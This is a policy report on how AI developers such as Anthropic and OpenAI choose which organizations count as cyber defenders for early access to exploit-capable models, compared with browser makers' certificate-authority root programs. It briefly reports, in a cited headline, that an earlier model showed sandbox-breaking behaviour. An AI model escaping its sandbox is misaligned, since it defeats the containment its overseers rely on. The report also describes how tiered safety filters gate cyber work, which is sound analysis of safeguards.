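# Who Decides Which Organizations Count as Cyber Defenders for Early AI Access

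## What is decided, and who could decide it

Early access for cyber defenders means letting chosen organizations use a new AI model before the public can, or use abilities that the developer blocks for everyone else. The model is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the organizations agree to use it to repair systems they own, maintain or protect. The best-known programs are Project Glasswing, which the AI developer Anthropic began in April 2026, and OpenAI's Daybreak.

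The decider is whoever has the final say on admitting organizations to early access, refusing them and removing them. The organizations admitted make up the access list. A "defender" is any organization or person the decider has admitted, so the term reflects a decision, unlike "bank" or "hospital", which describe what an organization does.

### Why some developers hold a model back

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make it do something its owner never intended, such as hand over a password file. An exploit is a working method for taking advantage of the mistake. Defenders want exploits as well as attackers, because a security team with a thousand suspected flaws and twenty engineers needs to know which ones an intruder could use, and the surest way to find out is to try to exploit them. Both sides do the same work on the same code until they either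 patch the flaw or use it to break in, and an AI developer often cannot tell from the request alone which will follow. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) calls cybersecurity "inherently dual use".

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours, according to TechTarget's *Health-ISAC*. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Cyber, a model it trained for vulnerability research, had helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* cautions that outsiders have verified little of this so far. The same search for flaws cost $1.2 million and also produced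 patches, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, citing TechCrunch.

If a developer releases such a model to everyone on the same day, attackers benefit more than defenders, because an attacker needs only one flaw and can use it immediately, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a fix, test it, ship it, and wait for customers to install it. Staged release is meant to give defenders more time. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* calls this "a head start", and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls it a "defender's window", a brief and possibly temporary advantage.

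Another option is to release the model to everyone and have it refuse to help with attacks. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company had not done so by June because it knew of no developer with safeguards strong enough to stop harmful uses and precise enough to allow helpful ones. Its later public models have filters that block most cyber work, whether helpful or harmful. Anthropic tested the effect of these filters by having Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten simulated operations five times each, first with the settings for the public and then with those for approved attack testers. The filters stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt with the public settings but none with the testers' settings, which let the same model complete 34, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026).

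A head start lasts only until other companies catch up, and in June Anthropic expected many of them to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) cites an estimate that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by only 6 to 9 months. It argues that restricting access concentrates power in a few firms and agencies and draws money away from patching, but accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. That seems correct, though the case for staging access depends on giving the early months to organizations that will use them well. There are far more candidates than places. When Glasswing had about 200 members, Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

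### Four hard cases

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report written to help AI developers decide which organizations to put first, scores candidates on criticality, meaning how much depends on the organization, and maturity, meaning how securely and competently it could use the model. These scales help, but they leave much of the choice open.

Some security firms break into clients' networks for a fee and report how they got in. Their work looks much like a criminal's, except that the client has signed a contract for it. Criminals can also use the same tools. They have abused Cobalt Strike, a legitimate program for simulating intrusions, since it appeared in 2012, including against hospitals. A joint effort by its owner, a health-sector body and Microsoft made serious headway against this abuse only in 2023. Anthropic and OpenAI both admit such firms on conditions. Anthropic lets them test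 only systems they have authority to assess. OpenAI requires explicit authorization for any system the user does not own, and forbids users to pass their Daybreak access on to customers. Whoever admits such a firm is therefore relying on its contracts with third parties, most of which the decision-maker will never see.

Every bank defends itself, but there are thousands of banks, they compete, and each mainly protects its own customers. OpenAI named Bank of America, BNY and Citi among the participants in its program, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*. These are large and capable institutions whose failure would hurt many people. A community bank has less to lose in total and much less ability to find its own flaws. Both kinds of bank are defenders, but a decider who ranks by consequence will choose Citi, while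 one who ranks by need will choose the community bank.

Lone researchers pose the opposite problem, because they have plenty of skill but no institution behind them. *Asymmetry by Design* calls people like them "force multipliers", since one person's discovery of a flaw in common software protects everybody who runs it, but places them second in line, after organizations on which more depends. An identity check establishes who a researcher is but does little to predict what she will do. Anthropic looks for a record of reporting vulnerabilities, which is sensible but shuts out newcomers, and it excludes individuals from its attack-testing tier. OpenAI accepts individual applications for Daybreak Blue, the milder of its two tiers, but not for Daybreak Red. TechCrunch reports that some researchers complain that the limits on Blue leave them behind attackers who use downloadable models with the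 safeguards removed.

The military network operator is the hardest of the four to classify because it can be both a defender and an attacker. NATO's Communications and Information Agency uses OpenAI's models to protect allied networks, which is clearly defense. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* also describes the company's support for Crossed Swords, a 2026 exercise in which participants built and deployed AI agents for cyber operations. In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA), which *Asymmetry by Design* counts among the most important defenders, shares a campus with US Cyber Command, the military's cyber arm (photograph in Breaking Defense, 2026). An armed force that finds a flaw in widely used software can report it or keep it for use against an enemy. Its allies may see it as a defender, while its rivals see it as an attacker.

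### The six steps of an access decision

"Deciding" covers several jobs, and it helps to separate them.

1. Writing the criteria. Someone states what an applicant must be or do. For the roughly 150 organizations that joined Glasswing in June 2026, Anthropic looked for software whose compromise could be catastrophic; for most of them it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.
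2. Nominating. A name reaches the decider because the organization applies, because a third party puts it forward, or because the decider goes looking.
3. Verifying. Someone checks that the applicant is who it claims to be, that it has authority over the systems it wants to test, and that it can keep intruders away from the model. *Asymmetry by Design* suggests audits, security certificates, past incidents and references from peers as evidence.
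4. Approving. Someone gives the yes or no, and often a partial yes, with some abilities unlocked and others not.
5. Supervising, and if necessary removing. Anthropic, for instance, requires most participants to let it retain data so that it can watch for misuse.
6. Hearing appeals. Someone reconsiders a refusal or a removal, preferably someone other than the person who made it. OpenAI tells approved users to contact Support when a filter wrongly blocks a request, but its Daybreak rules offer no route for an applicant it has turned down.

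One body can control all six steps, or several can share them. In late June 2026 OpenAI built and ran a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which only customers approved by the Trump administration could use, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. Since October Anthropic has vetted each member of its least restricted tier together with the US government, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Sharing can bring in knowledge that one body lacks, but it can also leave a rejected applicant unsure who rejected it. If the criteria stay hidden, outsiders cannot check the later steps against them. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* makes roughly this complaint, reporting that companies badly want the government's "trusted partner" status and that outsiders do not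 understand how membership works.

### Four kinds of decider, and four questions for each

Four kinds of body could plausibly hold some or all of these steps.

- AI developers made the model and can switch a customer's access on or off.
- Governments and their security agencies can press or order developers to admit or exclude an organization, and they have intelligence about threats that nobody else has.
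- Industry bodies, such as the information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs) through which firms in one sector exchange threat information, know their own members.
- Computer emergency response teams (CERTs) handle security incidents and coordinate the repair of flaws, often for a whole country.

Four questions apply to each possible decider: whom it answers to, what it gains, whether political pressure can influence its decisions, and whether it knows enough to judge. A decider is accountable if it owes reasons to someone who can reverse its decision or penalize it for a bad one. A company's duty to its shareholders does little for an applicant it has refused. Developers also sell to the firms they vet, which is presumably why OpenAI states that a purchase alone does not guarantee Daybreak access. A government agency may want the model for itself, and an industry body has paying members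 to please. Political pressure could get a minister's friend in or keep a critic out. Judging an application well requires knowing both what the model can do and how the applicant runs its systems. Developers know the model well, but a sector body or a national CERT is more likely to understand the applicant's systems.

### A regional hospital applies

Suppose a regional hospital has a small IT department and keeps its patient records in software bought from a vendor. It wants early access to find the vulnerabilities in its network before a ransomware gang does.

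Whether the hospital qualifies depends largely on who wrote the criteria. If an applicant has to matter to 100 million people, the hospital fails, though the vendor of its records software might pass. Under the rules Anthropic has used since October, the hospital can apply for the basic tier as an operator of critical infrastructure. The White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lists rural hospitals among the operators whose access federal agencies should ease. *Asymmetry by Design* would give the hospital priority as a "low-maturity critical actor", but it also recommends a minimum standard, including a track record of resolving incidents, that a poor hospital may not meet.

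Next, someone has to nominate the hospital. It can nominate itself if anyone there has the time. Health executives told Becker's Hospital Review in *Health systems push to be ‘at the table’ on Anthropic’s Mythos* about thin or negative margins and slow purchasing, and one complained that healthcare appeared to be absent from Glasswing's early partners. The June expansion added some healthcare partners. A better-connected body could nominate the hospital instead, such as Health-ISAC or the cybersecurity group that the Coalition for Health AI (2026) set up in August, with nearly 100 members, to write practical guidance for hospitals. Government could also do so through the federal program of free security help for rural hospitals that Geller (2026) reported in *US launches program to deliver free cybersecurity help to rural hospitals*, or through Project Lifeline 250, whose pilot in South Carolina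 Salivio (2026) described in *White House backs cyber pilot to shield rural hospitals*. None of these exists to fill access lists, but all of them already deal with hospitals and could vouch for one.

A verifier can easily confirm a hospital's identity from its license and address. It is harder to determine how much authority the hospital has over its systems, because it runs records software whose code it doesn't own, and permission to scan its own network may not extend to reverse engineering the vendor's product. The verifier also has to consider whether an intruder who broke into the hospital's systems would gain access to the model.

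Anthropic aims to answer applications to its basic tier within a few days. If the hospital had needed government approval, as OpenAI's customers did in June, it would have been waiting on officials who may never have heard of it. Using the access also costs money. OpenAI is backing a $1 billion program to subsidize access for public agencies and essential services with limited resources. Without such help, approval may make no practical difference to the hospital.

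Supervising hospitals is especially difficult because the developer wants to keep records of use to spot abuse, and a hospital's files are full of patients' details. The privacy contracts that US hospitals need with such suppliers already slow their purchasing. Anthropic has promised an option that would let eligible companies hold the data in cloud systems they control. Removing a hospital's access is also difficult. If an attacker takes over a staff account and uses it to attack other networks, the supervisor has good reason to cut the hospital off, but the hospital's own team may be using the model at that moment to force the attacker out.

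Suppose the hospital is turned down because its security is too weak. The hospital objects that weak security is why it applied. OpenAI publishes no procedure for raising that objection, and the executive order states that it creates no right anyone can enforce against the government. The hospital can apply again, try another developer, or hope that its software vendor gets access and passes on the fixes. UNC Health in North Carolina was already preparing to receive fixes through vendors. It was working with vendors whose updates drew on the new models, and had begun talking to its clinical staff about quicker maintenance windows.

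## How AI developers choose defenders themselves

Anthropic started with companies whose code many others run, so a hospital's software vendor had a better chance of early access than the hospital did. When it announced Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, Anthropic named eleven outside partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. It had also admitted more than 40 unnamed organizations that build or maintain critical software. On June 2, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries. Many of these were also vendors, but the new group included industries that were barely represented in the first, such as power, water and communications.

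### Inside Project Glasswing

Anthropic largely chose the members itself, in consultation with the US government, and explained little beyond its criterion. It estimated that a major attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people, but gave no method for the estimate. The maker of a phone operating system would exceed that number by any method. For a company whose code is inside other companies' products, the number depends on how far down the chain of customers Anthropic counted. Anthropic also didn't explain why it admitted the partners that fell short of 100 million.

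Neither announcement gave ordinary companies a way to apply, although open-source maintainers could request access through a separate program. Anthropic presumably learned of candidates through existing contacts or lobbying. Glasswing at first had no Indian members, and Nasscom, the trade association of India's software industry, reportedly wrote to Anthropic that Indian companies maintain code used worldwide and should be included, according to The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026). The June group did include Indian organizations, though it is unclear whether the letter made any difference. A company with no association to write on its behalf had no obvious way to make a similar appeal.

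Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model, but the June announcement did not list those requirements. In August, Anthropic was still adding members alongside US government partners, and SecurityWeek described the required controls only as strict. Anthropic did not publish how many organizations it had turned down, why it refused them, its rules for removing a partner or any way to appeal.

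Anthropic also never published the full list, although it named the project after a butterfly with transparent wings partly to stand for the openness it recommends to others. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that the company declined to name the organizations it added in June. There is a decent argument for withholding names, since a water utility may not want attackers to know that it is looking for holes in its systems. The argument is weaker for a large software company, and some members announced themselves anyway, including the security vendor Rapid7 on its website. A list pieced together from such announcements will therefore include the members that gain from publicity and miss the rest.

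### From a chosen list to published rules

On October 6 Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which until then had given vetted security professionals looser filters on less capable models. Applicants can now see most of the requirements. *Cyber Verification Program*, the help page that set out the rules in early December, describes three tiers.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
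|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Responding to incidents, analyzing malware, checking whether flaws are real | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits | Break-in tests on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Main evidence | Identity or business registration, and a description of the security work | Proof that the testing team is competent | Authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access blocks |
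| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for an answer | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

For the Red Team tier, Anthropic relies heavily on the judgment of others. A firm that tests clients' systems can qualify with one of several credentials: authority to issue identifiers in CVE, the public catalog of known flaws; a recent credit in that catalog; full membership of the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association; or a testing accreditation such as CREST's. A smaller firm with none of these needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognized certificates, and a redacted contract, report or client reference from the past twelve months.

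Anthropic relies on applicants' own statements for much of their account security. Defense applicants attest that they use multi-factor login and replace API keys, the passwords programs use to access the model, at least every seven days. From December 15, Anthropic bars long-lived keys and requires a phishing-resistant login method. Red Team applicants also attest to background checks and company-controlled devices. Anthropic's console enforces some of these requirements by keeping a workspace inactive until its settings comply.

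The rules also require a security company to get separate approval for each service it sells using the program. Customers of its managed services may receive only finished work that the company's own staff have reviewed. Selling without approval is grounds for removal. These rules give Anthropic some information about client relationships that it would otherwise have to take on trust.

An unsuccessful applicant can apply again after seven days, which helps someone who sent the wrong document but does little for someone whose documents Anthropic misjudged. Anthropic promises an email with a decision or a request for more information, but it does not promise reasons and describes no appeal to anyone else. It reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" when it sees activity that violates its policies.

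The merger changed who counts as a defender. Under Glasswing, Anthropic ranked organizations by how much damage an attack on them could do, whereas the verification program admits anyone who meets its requirements. invidis' *Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that by November Anthropic had admitted signageOS, whose software manages more than 180,000 digital screens. In October 2025, a breach of another supplier's content system had put a false bomb warning on bus-stop displays in Los Angeles, but few people would have put signageOS among the first 200 organizations. The company already held two recognized security certificates, and under the new program Anthropic no longer has to judge whether screens matter more than email servers.

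Existing Glasswing members, however, move into Specialized Access, the least restricted tier, and do not need new approval for the models they already use, according to Help Net Security. New applicants for that tier must prove they have authority to test critical systems, and Anthropic tells them that most critical-infrastructure organizations doing defensive work do not need Specialized Access. Some of the original partners could surely prove such authority, but a software vendor whose job is to fix its own code might not be able to.

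Anthropic has since added other ways to get access. Companies on the Claude Enterprise plan can use Mythos 5.2, released on November 9, through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws, even if they have not joined the verification program, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). On December 1, the model became available on Amazon's separate cloud for US government work to verified public-sector security teams that meet extra conditions, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026).

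### OpenAI's route through Daybreak

Anthropic picked a list by hand and later opened applications, while OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber program in February 2026 with automated identity checks. In April, OpenAI added higher tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The program is now called Daybreak.

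An organization that wants to join tells OpenAI about its security capabilities, the defensive work it plans and the account it will use. OpenAI then weighs the risks, the intended use, how well the applicant has verified its identity, and its ability to strengthen security more widely. In hard cases, the last factor favors a well-known researcher or a security vendor, whose discoveries protect others, over a community bank that protects only itself. Applicants cannot easily check in advance how they will fare on this factor, and OpenAI warns that "Approval is not automatic."

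According to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide, individuals must be at least 18, verify their identity and secure their accounts with hardware keys, which are small physical devices that can't be copied remotely. Organizations mostly start on the Blue tier. The Red tier requires separate approval and makes them eligible for GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialist model, while the newer GPT-6 Cyber has a further requirement, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. Security companies that want to sell services built on Daybreak go through a separate partner program. OpenAI also limits its general-purpose flagship, GPT-6 Astra. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI said in September that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities.

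The developers also decide who gets help with the cost. OpenAI's $1 billion subsidy program, Frontline Defenders, covers water systems, electricity providers and local governments, among others. The company's president, Greg Brockman, announced it on September 3, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). Anthropic offers up to $15 million in credits to state, local, tribal and territorial governments, and smaller governments can apply for up to $100,000 each, StateScoop reported.

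### The results, and who checked them

Anthropic's evidence that it chose its partners well is mostly counts of the flaws found. On May 22, after about a month of work, Anthropic reported that it and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high- or critical-severity. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

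The partners supplied these numbers, each judging flaws in its own software, and Anthropic reported no outside check of the total. In a separate effort, Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 of its findings as high or critical. Six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, assessed 1,752 of those findings. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real flaws and 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical.

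Even the 90% may overstate the model's accuracy. The reviewed findings were probably not a random sample, according to the security company Echo, whose analysis appears in Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026). Echo also looked at 27 flaws that had received CVE numbers. The model had rated eight of them critical, but only one of those ratings stood after maintainers and independent scorers reviewed them. In one case, an attacker would need a privileged internal credential to exploit a flaw the model rated critical, and the software's maintainers rated it low. The people who run or maintain the software have this kind of knowledge, which is a reason to doubt that an AI developer can judge alone which organizations will make good use of its model.

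In October Anthropic raised its count of verified flaws that partners found between April and July to at least 129,000. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) says the figure comes from 33 survey reports covering only some partners, which sorted their findings in different ways. Anthropic expects the true number to be at least five times higher, CNA reported. Anthropic has not published how many of the 129,000 flaws the partners have fixed.

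VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is the harshest outside audit of Project Glasswing. In November, VulnCheck, a security vendor, counted 37,966 open-source findings in Anthropic's public record, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed. Since September, the record had grown by nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 reports as not being vulnerabilities. As KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) pointed out, outsiders can see only the open-source findings. The record omits flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, therefore read the 217 too broadly in presenting it as the total that the project had got fixed.

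So outsiders know least about the organizations Anthropic selected. Responding to the May update, Bruce Schneier, a veteran security technologist, complained that almost none of the reported flaws had been patched and that Anthropic's answer to requests for detail was, in effect, "trust us" (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic can fairly defend some of this secrecy, because researchers by long convention keep a flaw private for up to 90 days so that users can update before attackers learn of it. That convention explains why Anthropic cannot describe an unpatched hole in a bank's software, but not why it hasn't published the total number of flaws fixed or the average time a partner took to fix one. Those figures would come closer to testing the choice of partners than the number of bugs found, since a company with a huge codebase and a large budget will always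 find a lot of bugs. Anthropic (2026) conceded in October, when it launched a new program for critical infrastructure and open-source software, that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk sufficiently.

### Why let the developer decide

The best argument for letting developers choose is speed. Anthropic knew what Mythos could do before anyone else, and many partners had been using it for several weeks before the project became public. Eight weeks after the announcement, the company was expanding access from 50 organizations to 200. A new public body would probably have spent that time writing rules, leaving defenders with less of a head start. But speed depends on having enough staff, and high demand has already pushed Red Team reviews past their two-week target.

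Developers also know their own models. Anthropic can switch its filters on and off, so it could measure how they behaved at each tier. Opus 5.5 succeeded in 68% of its simulated operations with Red Team settings and in 67.6% with no safeguards, which represents Specialized Access, the top tier. On that test, the top tier gave an attacker no advantage over the middle tier. An outside decision-maker would want to know this before spending months on vetting for the top tier, and would have trouble finding it out without the developer's help.

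A developer can also watch for misuse and act at once. By default, Anthropic has people review the warnings that its automated systems generate from retained data. But it exempts some customers from data retention, and they can use the program without Anthropic keeping any of their data. On Amazon's Bedrock service, which cannot yet support human review, the program is open only to organizations with this exemption. The case that a developer can spot misuse is therefore weakest for the customers with the strongest privacy terms. A developer can also monitor only its own product, so a user whom Anthropic removes may continue with another company's model.

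### What a place on the list is worth

Three of Glasswing's eleven named outside partners (Amazon, Google and Microsoft) run the clouds through which participants can buy Mythos. Amazon and Google have also invested in Anthropic, and Google competes with it directly. Three others, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products to companies that had no access. All of them have a good claim to be included, because an enormous number of people depend on their software. The conflict is hard to assess from outside because ranking companies by importance would produce much the same list at the top as ranking them by commercial value. The two rankings would differ lower down, among the mid-ranked vendors and utilities that Anthropic never named.

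Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the first 50 or so organizations, which would come to about $2 million each if divided equally. After the credits, it set a price of $25 per million tokens (roughly, word fragments) that a participant feeds into the model and $125 per million that the model produces. The organizations that Anthropic admits as defenders therefore become its customers if they stay. RTTNews' *Anthropic Boosts Project Glasswing To 150 Organizations In 15 Countries* (2026) notes that the June expansion followed a confidential filing to sell shares to the public and a $65 billion funding round. Adding more important institutions to the program is unlikely to have hurt the company with investors.

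Access is also a selling point. Booz Allen, a consulting firm that does much of its business with the US government, says that one of its analysts used Mythos to review eight working systems in 12 days, a job that used to take a larger team several months. A competitor without the model would struggle to match that in a bid. In November the chief executive of Data Ingenious, an Indian email and software company, wrote that Mythos 5.2 security was "now delivered to our customers". The statement left out which tier the company was on and what it had run so far. The company also lists itself as a member of Anthropic's partner network. Customers may well take admission as a sign of quality, although admission to Anthropic's basic tier mostly shows that an applicant is real and does security work.

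None of this shows that either developer has turned away a defender for commercial reasons. An outsider could not tell if one had, because neither company publishes its refusals.

In reply, Anthropic can point out that it is giving up sales by keeping Mythos from the general public, that it has paid for much of the early use, and that it admitted companies that compete with it. It also describes restricted access as a step toward general release. These are reasonable points, and the first is probably the strongest, since a company that cared only about revenue would have sold the model to everyone in April. But limiting access also benefits the company. Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move", and a firm can sincerely want to protect the internet and also enjoy the attention.

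Under OpenAI's rules, a purchase does not guarantee access, but existing customers can still have smaller advantages. *Part 1 OpenAI Daybreak Explained*, a guide by jakubfras, advises companies that want access for a whole security team to fill in the application or speak to their OpenAI representative. Anthropic likewise sends customers to their account teams if they want an exemption from data retention on Bedrock or were approved for the wrong account. Such help is common in business software, but in an access program it gives established customers a person to call when something goes wrong, while a regional hospital has to use a web form and wait seven days.

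In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent third-party body drawing on both the private and public sectors might, in the medium term, be the ideal home for this work. Anthropic has since published much better rules, added tiers and brought the US government into its top-level reviews, but applications still go to the company.

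## A private precedent: how browser makers decide whom to trust

Browser makers have kept similar private lists for decades. Mozilla (which makes Firefox), Google, Apple and Microsoft each decide, through a "root program", which organizations may vouch for the identity of websites. Like the AI developers, they are unelected companies with commercial interests. Their arrangement has nevertheless survived several angry disputes, and they have left a much fuller public record than Anthropic or OpenAI.

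### What a certificate authority does

When someone opens her bank's website, her browser must check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. The bank's server presents a certificate, a small file that ties the bank's domain name to an encryption key. A certificate authority, usually a company, signs the file after checking that the applicant controls the domain. The browser accepts the signature if the authority is on its list of trusted authorities, called a root store. Otherwise, the visitor sees a full-page warning, which few businesses can tolerate.

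Most authorities on the list can vouch for any site in the world, so a careless or dishonest one endangers people who have never dealt with it. Mozilla's *CA/Maintenance and Enforcement* describes how an attacker on a compromised network could use a false certificate to pass off a fake site as the real one. Authorities can also give their power to others. *Maintaining digital certificate security* (Langley, 2015) reports that in March 2015 Google discovered unauthorized certificates for several of its domains. They came from an intermediate authority apparently held by a company called MCS Holdings. MCS got that power from CNNIC, China's internet registry, which every major root store included.

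### Getting onto the list

A company that wants Firefox to trust the certificates it issues files its documents in the Common CA Database (CCADB), a shared record that Mozilla runs and other browser makers use. It has to publish its operating rules, prove that an auditor watched it create its master key, and supply annual audits with no gaps since then. Mozilla charges no fee, but the company also has to explain how its inclusion would benefit Firefox users.

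Mozilla's staff check that the file is complete and then study it for six to twelve weeks. A public discussion runs for six weeks on the CCADB mailing list, where the applicant is expected to answer questions. The browser maker that opened the discussion then lists any objections the applicant left unanswered. Mozilla decides after a further seven days for last comments. The whole process takes four to eight months if nothing goes wrong, according to Mozilla's *CA/Root Inclusion Overview*.

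Google, Apple and Microsoft each run their own program for deciding which certificate authorities to trust. Programs that hold public discussions can share one through CCADB, but each makes its own decision. Google admits an authority only if its value to Chrome users exceeds the risk. Microsoft's *Program Requirements* let government-run authorities certify websites only under domain endings that their own governments issue. Apple (2026) finalizes additions to the fall versions of its systems by the end of June. It also seems to consider how active an applicant is in the industry's joint work, judging by the questionnaire that IdenTrust (2025), a certificate authority, answered for it.

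Much of that joint work happens in the CA/Browser Forum, where authorities and browser makers agree on minimum standards for issuing certificates. No single organization, including Google, can grant exceptions to these standards, according to Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026). Browser makers can add stricter rules. Google requires authorities to publicly report every failure, however small. Since June 15, 2026, it has also required them to enter each certificate in a public log before issuing it, so anyone can look up what an authority has signed.

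Despite these procedures, the browser makers keep nearly as much discretion on paper as Anthropic does. Mozilla can remove an authority "at any time and for any reason" and doesn't have to explain its inclusion decisions. In *Apply for Inclusion* (2025), Google likewise disclaims any duty to justify itself. Mozilla does allow appeals to a committee of Firefox's technical leaders, and it promises to publicize a removal when an authority has broken Mozilla's rules. The browser makers' programs differ from Project Glasswing, whose detailed criteria Anthropic never published, mostly in how much outsiders can see before and after a decision.

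### Removal for poor work

Symantec, which sold certificates under names such as VeriSign, Thawte and GeoTrust, was one of the largest certificate authorities when it lost browser makers' trust. In January 2017 a post on a public forum for security professionals flagged questionable certificates from its systems, according to Silicon Republic's *Google finalises plans to distrust Symantec certificates*. Google concluded that Symantec had let several other organizations issue certificates without proper oversight, as gHacks' *Google* reported.

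The two sides and many onlookers then argued for months on public mailing lists. Google had first proposed a cutoff of August 2017, and Mozilla preferred late 2017. Google's final proposal set the cutoff at April 2018 for the certificates it considered riskiest, those Symantec had issued before June 2016. By then, Chrome had already stopped accepting certificates that Symantec's old systems issued after December 1, 2017. Chrome 70 ended trust in the rest in October 2018. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) credits the debate with producing a plan that gave websites reasonable time to replace their certificates. Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, before the plan took effect.

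Google has since made removal less disruptive for websites. In June 2024 it announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, a long-established authority with many government and corporate customers, after a run of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. Certificates issued before the November cutoff kept working until they expired. Mozilla made the same decision that summer and set its own cutoff. Entrust sold its public certificate business to Sectigo, another authority, in early 2025.

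Google used the same method on May 30, 2025 against Chunghwa Telecom, Taiwan's largest telecom company, and Netlock, a Hungarian certificate authority. Chrome would reject their certificates only if they were dated after July 31, and companies could override the restriction on their own machines. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) gives fairly general reasons, mainly a pattern of compliance failures and no measurable progress after incidents the two firms had disclosed publicly.

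Despite two months' notice, Google's decision embarrassed Taiwan's government, because Chunghwa had built networks for most of its agencies. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that Ko Ju-chun, an opposition legislator, called the decision a "nuclear disaster" for digital trust. He said that avoiding Chrome was no solution because it had 65 percent of the global market. Chunghwa admitted that it had failed to complete some security procedures. Mozilla had considered removing the company in 2024, according to DigiTimes, which makes Google's decision harder to dismiss as a whim. Still, a single American company decided under its own rules whether many visitors to Taiwanese government sites would see a warning, and Taiwan's legislators could do little except object.

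### Refusal on suspicion

The disputes over Symantec, Entrust and Chunghwa concerned work that anyone could inspect. DarkMatter, a cybersecurity company in the United Arab Emirates, was a harder case because its certificates appeared to be in order. It applied to Mozilla in December 2017 and passed two rounds of audits. Reuters then reported that the company had taken over an Emirati hacking operation that broke into iPhones and targeted the wife of a jailed dissident.

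Wayne Thayer, who made Mozilla's certificate decisions, opened a public discussion on February 22 in *DarkMatter Concerns* (Thayer, 2019). He acknowledged that he knew of no direct evidence that DarkMatter had misused a certificate, but he thought misuse was likely. On July 9 he recommended refusing DarkMatter's application and distrusting the certificates it was already using under another authority.

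His colleague Kathleen Wilson agreed. She adopted another participant's comparison of admitting a certificate authority to guaranteeing a large loan, which nobody should do without being very sure of the borrower, because the guarantor has no recourse if things go wrong. She regretted not having thought that way about CNNIC, which Mozilla had admitted despite concerns people raised when it applied. DarkMatter could still offer certificates under an established authority, as long as that authority kept the keys and did the checking.

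By then, DarkMatter's affiliate Digital Trust had taken over the application. In the company's *Appeal to Mozilla Foundation Board of Directors* (2019), its lawyer alleged a conflict of interest, bias against an Emirati company and a breach of antitrust law, among other things. He noted that Mozilla earned 93 to 94 percent of its revenue from search engine companies, two of which ran competing root programs and had a stake in the certificate business.

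A committee of Mozilla's senior engineers rejected the appeal in February 2020. In *Top Level Module Committee Response to Dark Matter Root Inclusion Request Appeal* (Rescorla, 2020), the committee answered five of the six grounds individually and declined to rule on antitrust. It called the link between Mozilla's revenue and the refusal "tenuous at best", partly because Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit authority, already issued free certificates. The response doesn't mention that Mozilla had helped to found Let's Encrypt. The committee also held that passing audits was "a floor, not a ceiling". It mostly considered whether Thayer's judgment was reasonable, rather than judging the case afresh, and took seven months to do so.

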